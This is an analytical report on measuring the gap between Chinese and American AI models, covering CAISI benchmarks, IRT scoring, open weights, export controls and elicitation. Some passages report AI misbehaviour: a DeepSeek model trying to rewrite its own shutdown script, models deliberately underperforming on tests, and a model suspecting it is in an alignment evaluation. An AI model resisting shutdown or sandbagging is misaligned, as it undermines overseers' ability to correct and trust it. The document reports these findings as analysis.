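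| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would help estimators most, because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. The government could then learn about a capability months earlier than under the 30-day system. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Whether that helps with estimates depends on what the auditors examine and whether they may share it with the intelligence agencies.

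### What would settle the question

The record on DeepSeek would be the easiest place to start. The congressional intelligence committees could ask for everything the agencies wrote about the company before 20 January 2025, then publish the date of the first warning, if there was one, and the offices that received it. That would show whether the agencies lacked information, misjudged it or failed to get anyone's attention, without revealing how they obtained their information.

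Analysts could test the value of company accounts more fairly by comparing Z.AI and MiniMax, which are listed and have to publish theirs, with Moonshot, which does not. They could record forecasts of each company's next release date, compute and benchmark scores, and compare the errors after a year or two. If the forecasts for the listed companies were no more accurate, the accounts would be less useful than they look. Three companies are too few for a firm answer, but more Chinese developers may go public.

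The best evidence in the dispute about state control would be who decides which Chinese developers get scarce chips. If ministries allocate them according to a plan, analysts should concentrate on the ministries, but if companies mostly get chips by outbidding one another or finding their own suppliers, analysts will have to follow each company separately.

The U.S. government could write down its estimate of what each American company's best internal model can do, then ask the company what the model could actually do on that date. The size of the error would show how much of the uncertainty about China's lag comes from uncertainty about American models.

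## What published research and downloadable models reveal

Much of the evidence about Chinese AI is free to download. DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot publish the weights of their main models, usually with a technical report, and anyone with enough chips can run them. An analyst can therefore test a working copy of a rival's product as often as the budget allows, which Cold War agencies could almost never do with a rival's weapons.

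The developer still decides what to publish and when. This was a modest problem for most of 2026, because several leading Chinese developers seemed to be releasing their best models. New export rules in Beijing and a new policy at DeepSeek make it more likely that a developer will withhold a model just when it catches up with the best American ones.

### Captured aircraft and downloaded weights

On 6 September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, landed his MiG-25 at Hakodate in northern Japan and asked for asylum in the United States. Western air forces had feared the plane since the 1960s, when it began setting speed records. It had huge engines and large wings, and analysts who knew it only from a distance thought it might be a long-range fighter that could outfly anything in the West.

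American and Japanese specialists took Belenko's MiG-25 apart before Japan returned it to the Soviet Union in crates. Most of the airframe was steel, which made the plane very heavy. The radar was powerful but used vacuum tubes, and flying at top speed could wreck the engines. The plane was good at intercepting bombers, but it had a short range and turned badly. Analysts had judged its speed fairly well because radar could measure it, but they had guessed its range and agility from its shape.

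The aircraft didn't show what the Soviets would build next, but Belenko told his questioners about an improved version with a better radar, which became the MiG-31. The Soviet air force refitted its MiG-25s with a new radar because it had to assume that the Americans now knew how to defeat the old one.

A few other weapons reached the West through defectors and allies. In 1968 American pilots flew mock combat against a MiG-21 on loan from Israel, where an Iraqi pilot had defected with it in 1966. They had few spare parts for the single plane and had to return it by a set date. A tester who downloads a model can make a hundred copies, share them with colleagues and keep them permanently.

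The tester can also work in private. CAISI, the US government's AI testing office, downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It ran them on cloud servers it controlled instead of using the developers' own services, so neither company could see the test questions.

Running the weights directly also removes the filters a company puts around its online service. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 per cent of the time with them. A foreign analyst who had only the online service would have seen the lower figure.

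Testers can learn about a model's political slant as well as its skill, whereas captured Soviet radars revealed little about Soviet censorship. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it found that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of a set of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, and 7 per cent in English.

A model is harder to examine than an aircraft in one way. An engineer who finds steel where he expected titanium can work out how it affects the plane's range. Researchers can read all of a model's weights but can't work out from them what the model can do, so they have to test it on tasks, and they learn only about the tasks they try. The House Homeland Security Committee warned in November that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ from American models' in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. That is possible, but it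 is hard to know what test result would disprove it.

### How CAISI scores a model

CAISI starts by checking its installation of the model. It runs the model with the developer's recommended settings on a test for which the developer has published a score. For V4 Pro it used GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and for GLM-5.2 it added competition mathematics problems. If CAISI's score matches the developer's, a poor result on other tests is unlikely to come from a faulty set-up.

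CAISI then adds tests that the developer didn't choose. In one of them, PortBench, the model has to rewrite a working software tool in another programming language, and hidden test cases check the result. CAISI built PortBench itself and keeps the tasks private, so no developer can have trained on them. For V4 Pro, CAISI committed to the whole list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which the Chinese model looked worst.

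Finally, CAISI puts all the models on one scale using item response theory, a method from school examinations. An examiner who has many students' answers to many questions can estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

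Here θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the observed successes and failures. For its report on V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

In the published scores, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, and that 460-point lead multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93 per cent.

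The same lead can produce very different gaps in success rates, depending on how hard the tasks are. On tasks where V4 Pro succeeds 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99 per cent of the time, and a short test might not reveal the difference. On tasks where V4 Pro succeeds 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61 per cent of the time.

These figures are for single tasks, but a benchmark mixes easy and hard ones. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, V4 Pro averaged 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 averaged 79. If all the puzzles were equally hard, the formula would put GPT-5.5 at about 92. If V4 Pro instead had an 80 per cent chance on half the puzzles and 12 per cent on the rest, it would still average 46, but the formula would put GPT-5.5 at 82, close to the 79 CAISI measured.

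### Two months behind or eight

On benchmarks DeepSeek chose and published with V4 Pro, the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The percentages below are CAISI's.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
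| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench | Rewriting software tools | 44 | 60 | 78 |
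| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |

V4 Pro matched or slightly beat Opus 4.6 on the five mathematics and science tests, which supports DeepSeek's account in those subjects. It was 14 to 17 points behind on the last three tests in the table, all of which DeepSeek left out of its report. Those three tests account for most of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates.

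Chinese engineers may have tuned the model to well-known tests, or it may be worse at long and unfamiliar tasks. CAISI's results don't separate the two explanations. The PortBench tasks were secret, and only a limited number of outsiders may have seen those in ARC-AGI-2, but the hacking puzzles were public and V4 Pro did badly on them too. The eight-month estimate is probably the better guide for an official who wants to know how useful the model would be on new work, though the two-month estimate is fair for examination questions.

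The attachés at the 1955 Aviation Day display had a similar difficulty. The bombers they saw were real, but the Soviet air force had decided what would fly past.

The choice of benchmarks creates more uncertainty than the margin of error in the scores. GPT-5 scored about as well as V4 Pro, so the American frontier had risen by some 460 points in about eight months, or nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, the margin of error CAISI gave for V4 Pro's score, 28 points either way, is equivalent to about two weeks. Changing the set of benchmarks moved the estimated gap by six months.

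### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. This suggested that the gap between the best Chinese open-weight model and leading US models had narrowed since V4 Pro.

Some of the narrowing, from eight months in May to six in July, may have come from a change in the tests. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro on all seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and software. It did better on the hacking puzzles, with 39 per cent to V4 Pro's 32. But CAISI had also dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of the three tests on which V4 Pro had trailed most, so the two estimates are based on different sets of tests.

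Testers can be limited in what they measure when they don't have a model's weights, as happened with Kimi K3. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They ran only a selection of hacking tests because of the way the model was hosted, and they based their score for its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark, the 41 Chrome flaws. They gave no scores for mathematics, science or ordinary programming.

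Within those limits, K3 beat GLM-5.2 by 8 percentage points on the Chrome flaws and got six steps further on the simulated company network, but it was far behind the leading American models. One closed model had completed the whole network attack in six of ten attempts and another in seven, compared with one for K3.

Readers that month had to rely on less formal judgements of K3's general ability. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought it was at least four months behind the leading closed models, with a median guess of six. He also thought its benchmark scores probably overstated its ability.

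The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model's release, according to a translation in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). CAISI took 36 days to assess Kimi K2 Thinking and 22 to assess GLM-5.2. The K3 assessment took seven days and covered one field. A three-day deadline would help warn companies about an obvious danger, but an estimate of a model's lag made that quickly would probably rest on very few tests.

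### Objections to the scale

A single score hides uneven ability. GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall but four months behind at hacking, and Mowshowitz described K3's performance as jagged. CAISI's formula gives the more capable model a better chance on every task. V4 Pro scored 199 points lower than Opus 4.6 overall but beat it on four of the nine benchmarks, so the formula can't be exactly right. CAISI says it chose this simple version partly because it predicts results well, and now fits a separate scale for hacking.

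The weighting is also a choice. In the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, so two tests made up about two-fifths of the total. V4 Pro did badly on both, and CAISI had estimated the hacking score from only part of the test. A government might want hacking to count for more than a fifth if it worries about cyber attacks, or less if it worries about economic competition.

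Outsiders can't check the private tests. If CAISI published PortBench, developers could train on it and the test would lose its value. While CAISI keeps it secret, a Chinese company has to trust an American agency's account of how the company's model performed. CAISI could let a friendly government's testers run the same tasks, which would reduce some of the distrust without making the tasks public.

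The installation check also has a gap. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on a set of short science questions, but V4 Pro's weakest results included long tasks that required software tools. The tester's prompts, tools and token limits can affect results on those tasks considerably, so a set-up that works for short questions might still hold a model back.

Some readers will also doubt that an arm of the Commerce Department can be neutral about Chinese competitors. President Trump's AI plan ordered CAISI to assess Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick evidently welcomed the results of the first DeepSeek evaluation. The department's announcement, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), quotes him as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

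Not all of CAISI's later findings have supported that message. In September 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but by May 2026 it was reporting that V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Its estimates of the lag are also roughly in line with those of AISI in Britain. CAISI has superiors who want a particular answer, as the Air Force's bomber analysts did. But anyone can download the same models and repeat CAISI's public tests, which was not possible with the Air Force's count.

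### What papers and code add

Published engineering can reveal how well a company uses its chips, which a test of the model can't. On 2 December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Cui (2026) reported in *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* that this software was already handling heavy public traffic for the V4.1 Flash model.

DeepSeek reported operating figures for requests averaging 98,400 input tokens. The first token of the answer typically appeared after 277 milliseconds, and the rest followed at about 138 tokens a second. The system could reuse earlier calculations for 97.2 per cent of the input, so on average it processed only about 2,800 tokens afresh for each request.

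CIA analysts had to infer what Soviet factories could do, whereas DeepSeek has published its production method and some of the results. An analyst with access to Ascend chips can run the code and check the reported speeds. Doing so would improve any estimate of what China can do with chips it makes itself, and would help test the assumption that American export controls leave Chinese developers without good hardware to run their models on.

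The release leaves out some of the details an estimator would most want. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese government-affiliated institute, told Cui that DeepSeek had not published all the parts that store earlier calculations across many machines and share work between them. An estimator also can't tell from the speeds how many chips DeepSeek has. Zhong added that moving everyday use to Huawei chips could free more powerful chips for training the next model. If DeepSeek does that, its next model might be better than its known supply of foreign chips would suggest.

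### Whether China still releases its best models

As of early December 2026, some leading Chinese developers apparently release their best models, some don't, and the Chinese government has given itself the means to stop those that do. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, wrote in August that China "apparently shares its best with everyone", while American companies kept even their older models closed. Outsiders can't confirm this, because nobody outside DeepSeek, Z.AI or Moonshot has a list of the models they have trained.

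Not every Chinese company has released its strongest models for download. ByteDance has sold its strongest Doubao models as a service, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen3-Max in 2025 while giving away smaller models. An analyst who tested only downloadable models would have known rather little about ByteDance, one of the richest technology companies in China.

Developers have good reasons to publish. Webster notes that open release brings a start-up attention, investors and recruits. It also helps a company with too few chips to serve many customers while training its next model, because other people can run the current one on their own machines. These reasons could weaken as Chinese developers get more chips or come under more pressure to make money.

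In the second half of 2026, the Chinese government was deciding how tightly to control AI. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI attended talks with officials about new limits, partly because of concern over American models such as Mythos. Soon afterwards, Xi Jinping gave a speech calling for openness in AI as well as security and control. Webster took this to mean that the government had not yet decided between them. He inferred that officials had not considered the release of V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 an unacceptable risk, since they could have prevented it.

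On 16 October, in a joint notice with the science ministry, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and invited comments until 15 November. It also told companies to start registering exports of those technologies at once, with details of the recipient, the country and the intended use. The proposed controls exempt technology that is already public through open release or academic papers.

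The ministry's spokesperson promised automatic licences for new open releases, to be granted more or less on application. Selling access to a model through a website or an online service would not count as exporting it. The draft is stricter on a few technologies. It would ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious code and restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the draft would also ban the export of core technology for large models trained on sensitive state data and for agents that serve national defence.

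Releases continued. On 22 October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model, on 4 November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), took the rules as a sign that Beijing could cut off the supply but was not yet doing so. The evidence so far fits her reading, but seven weeks without a visible refusal is a weak guide to how officials would treat a much stronger model.

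DeepSeek then set its own limits in a policy published on 3 December, which treats putting a model online and releasing its weights as separate decisions. Before releasing weights, its staff will test the model without filters in four areas: cyber attacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, they will compare it with the best downloadable model and the best closed ones.

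| DeepSeek's tier | How the model compares in a given area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | Standard safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Extra risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a documented margin of safety below DeepSeek's limits |

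Any model that sets a new open-weight record in even one of the four areas needs the committee's approval. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's own management and teams. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek also relies on its experts' judgement rather than numerical thresholds, so outsiders will have trouble telling whether it has followed the policy.

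L3 complicates estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. If DeepSeek trained a model that hacks as well as the best American one and the committee refused to release its weights, the best DeepSeek model anyone could download would be an older or weaker one. Testers who looked only at downloads would still report a lag of several months, even though the real lag had disappeared. Beijing's proposed ban on exporting malicious-code technology could have the same effect if officials applied it to general models that are very good at hacking.

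This had not obviously happened by September, when Zhipu's newest open-weight model already rivalled Mythos Preview at building exploits. But the government's rules and DeepSeek's policy came later. From now on, a long measured lag in hacking is better evidence of how far behind China is than a lag that has stopped shrinking.

Models built for the state are a separate problem. The draft controls cover models trained on sensitive data, and such models were never likely to appear on Hugging Face. An American laboratory could estimate what the Chinese military might have built by training a released Chinese model further on comparable American data, but it still would not know which models the military had built.

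### What silence can reveal

In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin.

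He was right. American physicists had been withholding papers on fission since 1940. His letter may have mattered less than the story suggests, because Soviet spies had already obtained a British report on the bomb in 1941. From the silence he could infer only that a programme probably existed, not how large it was or when it would succeed.

The inference worked because so many people had stopped publishing at once on a subject that had filled the journals a year or two earlier. Silence is stronger evidence of a secret breakthrough when it is rare without one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival has made a breakthrough, and an 80 per cent chance that a rival with one would go silent. Silence then raises the first estimate to about 82 per cent if a rival without a breakthrough would go silent 2 per cent of the time, but only to about 23 per cent if it would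 do so 30 per cent of the time.

Chinese AI is usually closer to the second case. The reported causes of Z.AI's delay with GLM-5.5, for example, had nothing to do with secrecy. Another company might keep a model closed to make customers pay for it. An analyst who read every late release as a sign of a hidden breakthrough would repeat the Air Force's 1960 argument that the missing missiles must be in the places nobody had photographed.

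DeepSeek's new policy should make it a little easier to infer why the company withholds a model's weights. It plans to state in the published description of each new model which risks it assessed and why it released the model. If DeepSeek puts a strong model online but doesn't release the weights, one possible explanation is a high score in one of the four risk areas. The company could also cite safety when its real reason was revenue, so testers would need to try the online version before drawing a conclusion.

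### What would settle the question

CAISI could test each Chinese company's best online model alongside its best downloadable one, using the same benchmarks on the same day. If the two models' scores stayed within a few weeks' progress of each other, the downloadable models would be a fair sample of what the company sells. The online tests would need new tasks each time because the company could record the questions. The company's filters might also hide some of the online model's hacking ability. Alibaba and ByteDance are the obvious companies to start with.

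An estimate based on public models would leave out models that a company uses only internally. To estimate how far ahead those are, analysts would need to know when each released model finished training. Engineers who change jobs would know these dates, and so would the companies that rent out the chips. If models are usually released two months after they finish training, and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best internal model's time horizon would be about 1.5 times that of the best public model.

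The Ministry of Commerce's register could show whether the state is holding models back, because companies have had to file there since 16 October before exporting the listed technologies. If the ministry kept approving each developer's strongest model, downloadable models would still be a good guide to the best that China has. A single refusal for a model that was unusually good at hacking would be a strong reason to stop relying on them for this.

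## Capabilities that show only under the right test

When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on competition mathematics in July 2026, it gave the model instructions recommended by its maker, Z.AI. GLM-5.2 scored between 95 and 99 per cent on three tests, level with the leading American models. The instructions ask for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score between 0 and 100 per cent. They contain no mathematics, yet CAISI found that the model scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without them, which would have made it look weaker than DeepSeek's older V4 Pro.

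The same model weights can produce different test results depending on how the model is tested. Researchers call getting a model to show the most it can do elicitation, which may involve prompts, tools, running time or further training. A latent capability is something a model can do that no one, perhaps not even its maker, has yet brought out. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found how to elicit it.

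### Same weights, different scores

The software around a model, which developers call a harness or scaffold, can matter far more than the wording of a question. It connects the model to tools such as a web browser and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still access.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. In September, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with an adapted one. The standard harness carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep. The adapted one also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories.

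Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the updated GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with the adapted harness. With the standard harness it scored 70.3 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November. The upgrade therefore added about 8 points on the standard harness, while switching to the adapted harness added 37 points to the older model's score and 30 to the newer one's.

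Nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the adapted harness supplied any rules or solutions, so the model must have solved the games itself once it could remember its own reasoning. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore gives the harness too much credit. The higher score is the better guide to what OpenAI can do with the model, but an analyst comparing the model with a Chinese one that had only the standard harness should use the lower score.

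Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before acting, also affected the score. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 per cent at medium effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum. The medium run cost about $48,000 and the maximum run about $26,000, because the model finished the games in fewer moves at maximum effort. A tester who chose medium effort to save money would have spent more and underestimated what the model could do.

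*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses on five American models, using 139 questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The first harness had the model alternate between thinking and acting. The second split the work between a planner, an actor and a checker, and the third had the model write a complete plan before it started. On the harder questions, the choice of harness changed Opus 4.7's score by 14 percentage points, or by 28 once Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. GPT-5.5's score changed by only about 6 points.

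Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but the results did not support this. The exact effect sizes may not carry over to ordinary use, because Starace switched off every model's reasoning mode and one harness had different tools from the other two. Starace also cites a larger comparison of 33 harnesses, in which changing the harness made scores harder to predict but left the ranking of models stable. If the same holds for Chinese and American models, an estimated lag between them is more trustworthy than the scores it comes from, provided the testers tested both in the same way.

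### Longer runs and more attempts

A model may also do better simply because it has longer to work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When its history grew too long, a model could replace the older part with a summary and carry on. It could also submit up to 999 answers.

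| Test | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line computer work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (real software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
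| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

An analyst can't correct the score from a short test by adding a fixed number of points. On HealthBench, raising the limit more than 600 times made almost no difference. The two large gains also varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

Newer models tended to benefit more from longer tests. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On a set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues studied were still improving at 50 million tokens. Short tests may therefore underrate the strongest models most, which would make a follower look closer to the frontier than it is.

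There is some evidence that this has not badly distorted the measured lag in hacking. When AISI compared Chinese and American models in July, it allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its narrow hacking tasks. It then raised the limit to 50 million on a larger set of tasks, and each Chinese model still matched the same American model as before.

More attempts raise a score too. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the problem at least once in k attempts is

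1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in five attempts 23 per cent of the time, and at least once in fifty attempts 92 per cent of the time. The extra attempts are more useful when someone can recognise the right answer. A hacker can see whether an exploit works, so a model that usually fails may still be a serious threat if it can make fifty attempts. A doctor given fifty conflicting diagnoses is not much better off, because they still have to work out which one is right.

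McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any submitted answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the longer limit added 15.5 points when the model learned after each submission whether it was correct, and 8.3 points when it did not. Few people who ask a real question already know the answer, so the 8.3-point gain is probably the better guide to everyday use.

### Refusals and unreported settings

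Safeguards can make a capable model look weak, because a tester may record a refusal as a failure. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, though its testers easily got round this. For its July report, CAISI switched off the American models' external filters but left in place the refusals that developers had trained into all the models. A Chinese agency that tested only the public versions of American models would face those filters, so it would probably underestimate what the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic can do with the same weights.

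Several small handicaps can add up to a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, give the example of nine settings that each leave a model with 90 per cent of its full performance. If the settings act independently, the model keeps 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. This is only an illustration, because in practice the settings interact, and a good choice of one can make up for a bad choice of another.

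Many published scores come with too little detail to tell which handicaps applied. Gringras and Salahshoor audited thousands of academic papers that evaluated AI models. Among the full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21.2 per cent stated whether reasoning was turned on. An analyst who takes a Chinese model's scores from the academic literature will often not know how hard the testers tried to draw out its capabilities.

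### Cheap further training

A developer can also train a finished model further, which changes its weights. Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed this and other "post-training enhancements", including better prompts and tools, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. For most of the techniques, that increase was more than fivefold, and for some it was more than twentyfold. Further training typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training run.

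Those figures come from models that are several generations old. Developers have since built many of the techniques into their ordinary products, so applying the 2023 multipliers to a model from 2026 would count some of the gains twice.

DeepSeek's R1 showed how much more a base model could do with further training. DeepSeek reported that V3 solved 39 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition and that R1, built from the same base model, solved 80 per cent. The further training cost about 5 per cent as much as V3's official training run, and R1 came out 25 days after V3. During those 25 days, a foreign tester could have measured V3 perfectly without learning what DeepSeek was getting from the same base model.

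Because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, a military laboratory could download it and train it on the laboratory's own data. CAISI warns that people who run the weights themselves can also remove the model's refusals, but it did not test any model with its refusals removed. CAISI's scores are for the model as Z.AI released it, and someone with a particular purpose might get more capability from the same weights.

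### What the developer doesn't know

In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice about project management. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected computation needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

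Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it. A tester who had run a single copy for an afternoon would probably have concluded that the model could not break HAWK.

The model's second result shows how much a developer's persistence can matter. Anthropic asked it to improve on the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. At first the model would not try, and wrote that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher pointed out that models tend to assume the task is impossible and need a lot of prompting. After more encouragement and several days' work, the model found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. Neither result endangers a system in use, because nobody had deployed HAWK and the full AES cipher has more rounds of scrambling than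 the version the model attacked.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and sent HAWK's designers the attack in June. For at least part of that time, the company did not know that its model could do advanced cryptographic research. It then had to decide whether to trust the model's results. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it.

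A successful test sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failed test doesn't set a comparable upper bound. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 3 per cent, since a model with a 3 per cent chance would fail all 100 only about 5 per cent of the time. But that limit applies only to the prompt, tools and running time the tester used, and the same model might succeed on the first attempt with different ones.

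Developers acknowledge some of this uncertainty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

Stealing a rival's own assessment would therefore not settle what its model can do. A spy who copied Anthropic's files on Mythos Preview in April would have learned about its skill at finding software flaws but probably nothing about HAWK. By contrast, analysts could learn a missile's range from the Soviet manuals that Oleg Penkovsky passed to the West, and giving the launch crew better instructions would not have doubled that range.

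The stolen assessment would still be worth having, because a government can't plan to use an ability that nobody has found. The assessment may therefore be the best evidence of what the government intends to do with a model, but it is a poor guide to what the government might be able to do a month later. Within about a week, Anthropic's model went from refusing to attempt the AES problem to solving it.

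### Inflated demonstrations

Developers can also make a model look better than it is. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to chat with someone in real time about drawings and hand gestures. Google had used still images and typed prompts. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place in a popular ranking based on users' votes, but Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked far lower.

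A company can also mislead people with a true number. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra highlighted the 99.9 per cent score, as EconoTimes noted in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had measured that score, but someone who compared it with another company's result on the standard harness would have overestimated OpenAI's lead.

Outsiders could question Google and Meta or try their products, so they soon corrected the impressions the companies had given. A claim about a secret military model would be much harder to correct. A government could even present its own cryptographers' work as a model's. Anyone who ran the code for the HAWK attack could confirm that HAWK was weak, but not that an AI had found the weakness. To test a government's claim about its model, an observer would need to choose a new problem and watch the model work on it.

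### Models that score below their ability

Hidden ability is harder to detect than exaggerated ability, because a low score looks the same whether the model lacks the ability or isn't showing it. Researchers have shown in experiments that a developer can train a model to hide an ability from ordinary tests. They have also observed models deliberately doing worse on a test when the situation gave them a reason to.

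Chinese developers may now also have a reason to want low scores on hacking tests. DeepSeek's new release policy and Beijing's draft export controls both make it harder to publish models that are very good at hacking, so a company could publish a strong model more easily if it scored badly on those tests. No evidence has emerged that any company has deliberately lowered a model's score, but analysts can no longer assume that every developer wants the highest possible score on every test.

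A model may also recognise that it is being tested. On 2 December 2026, Britain's AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

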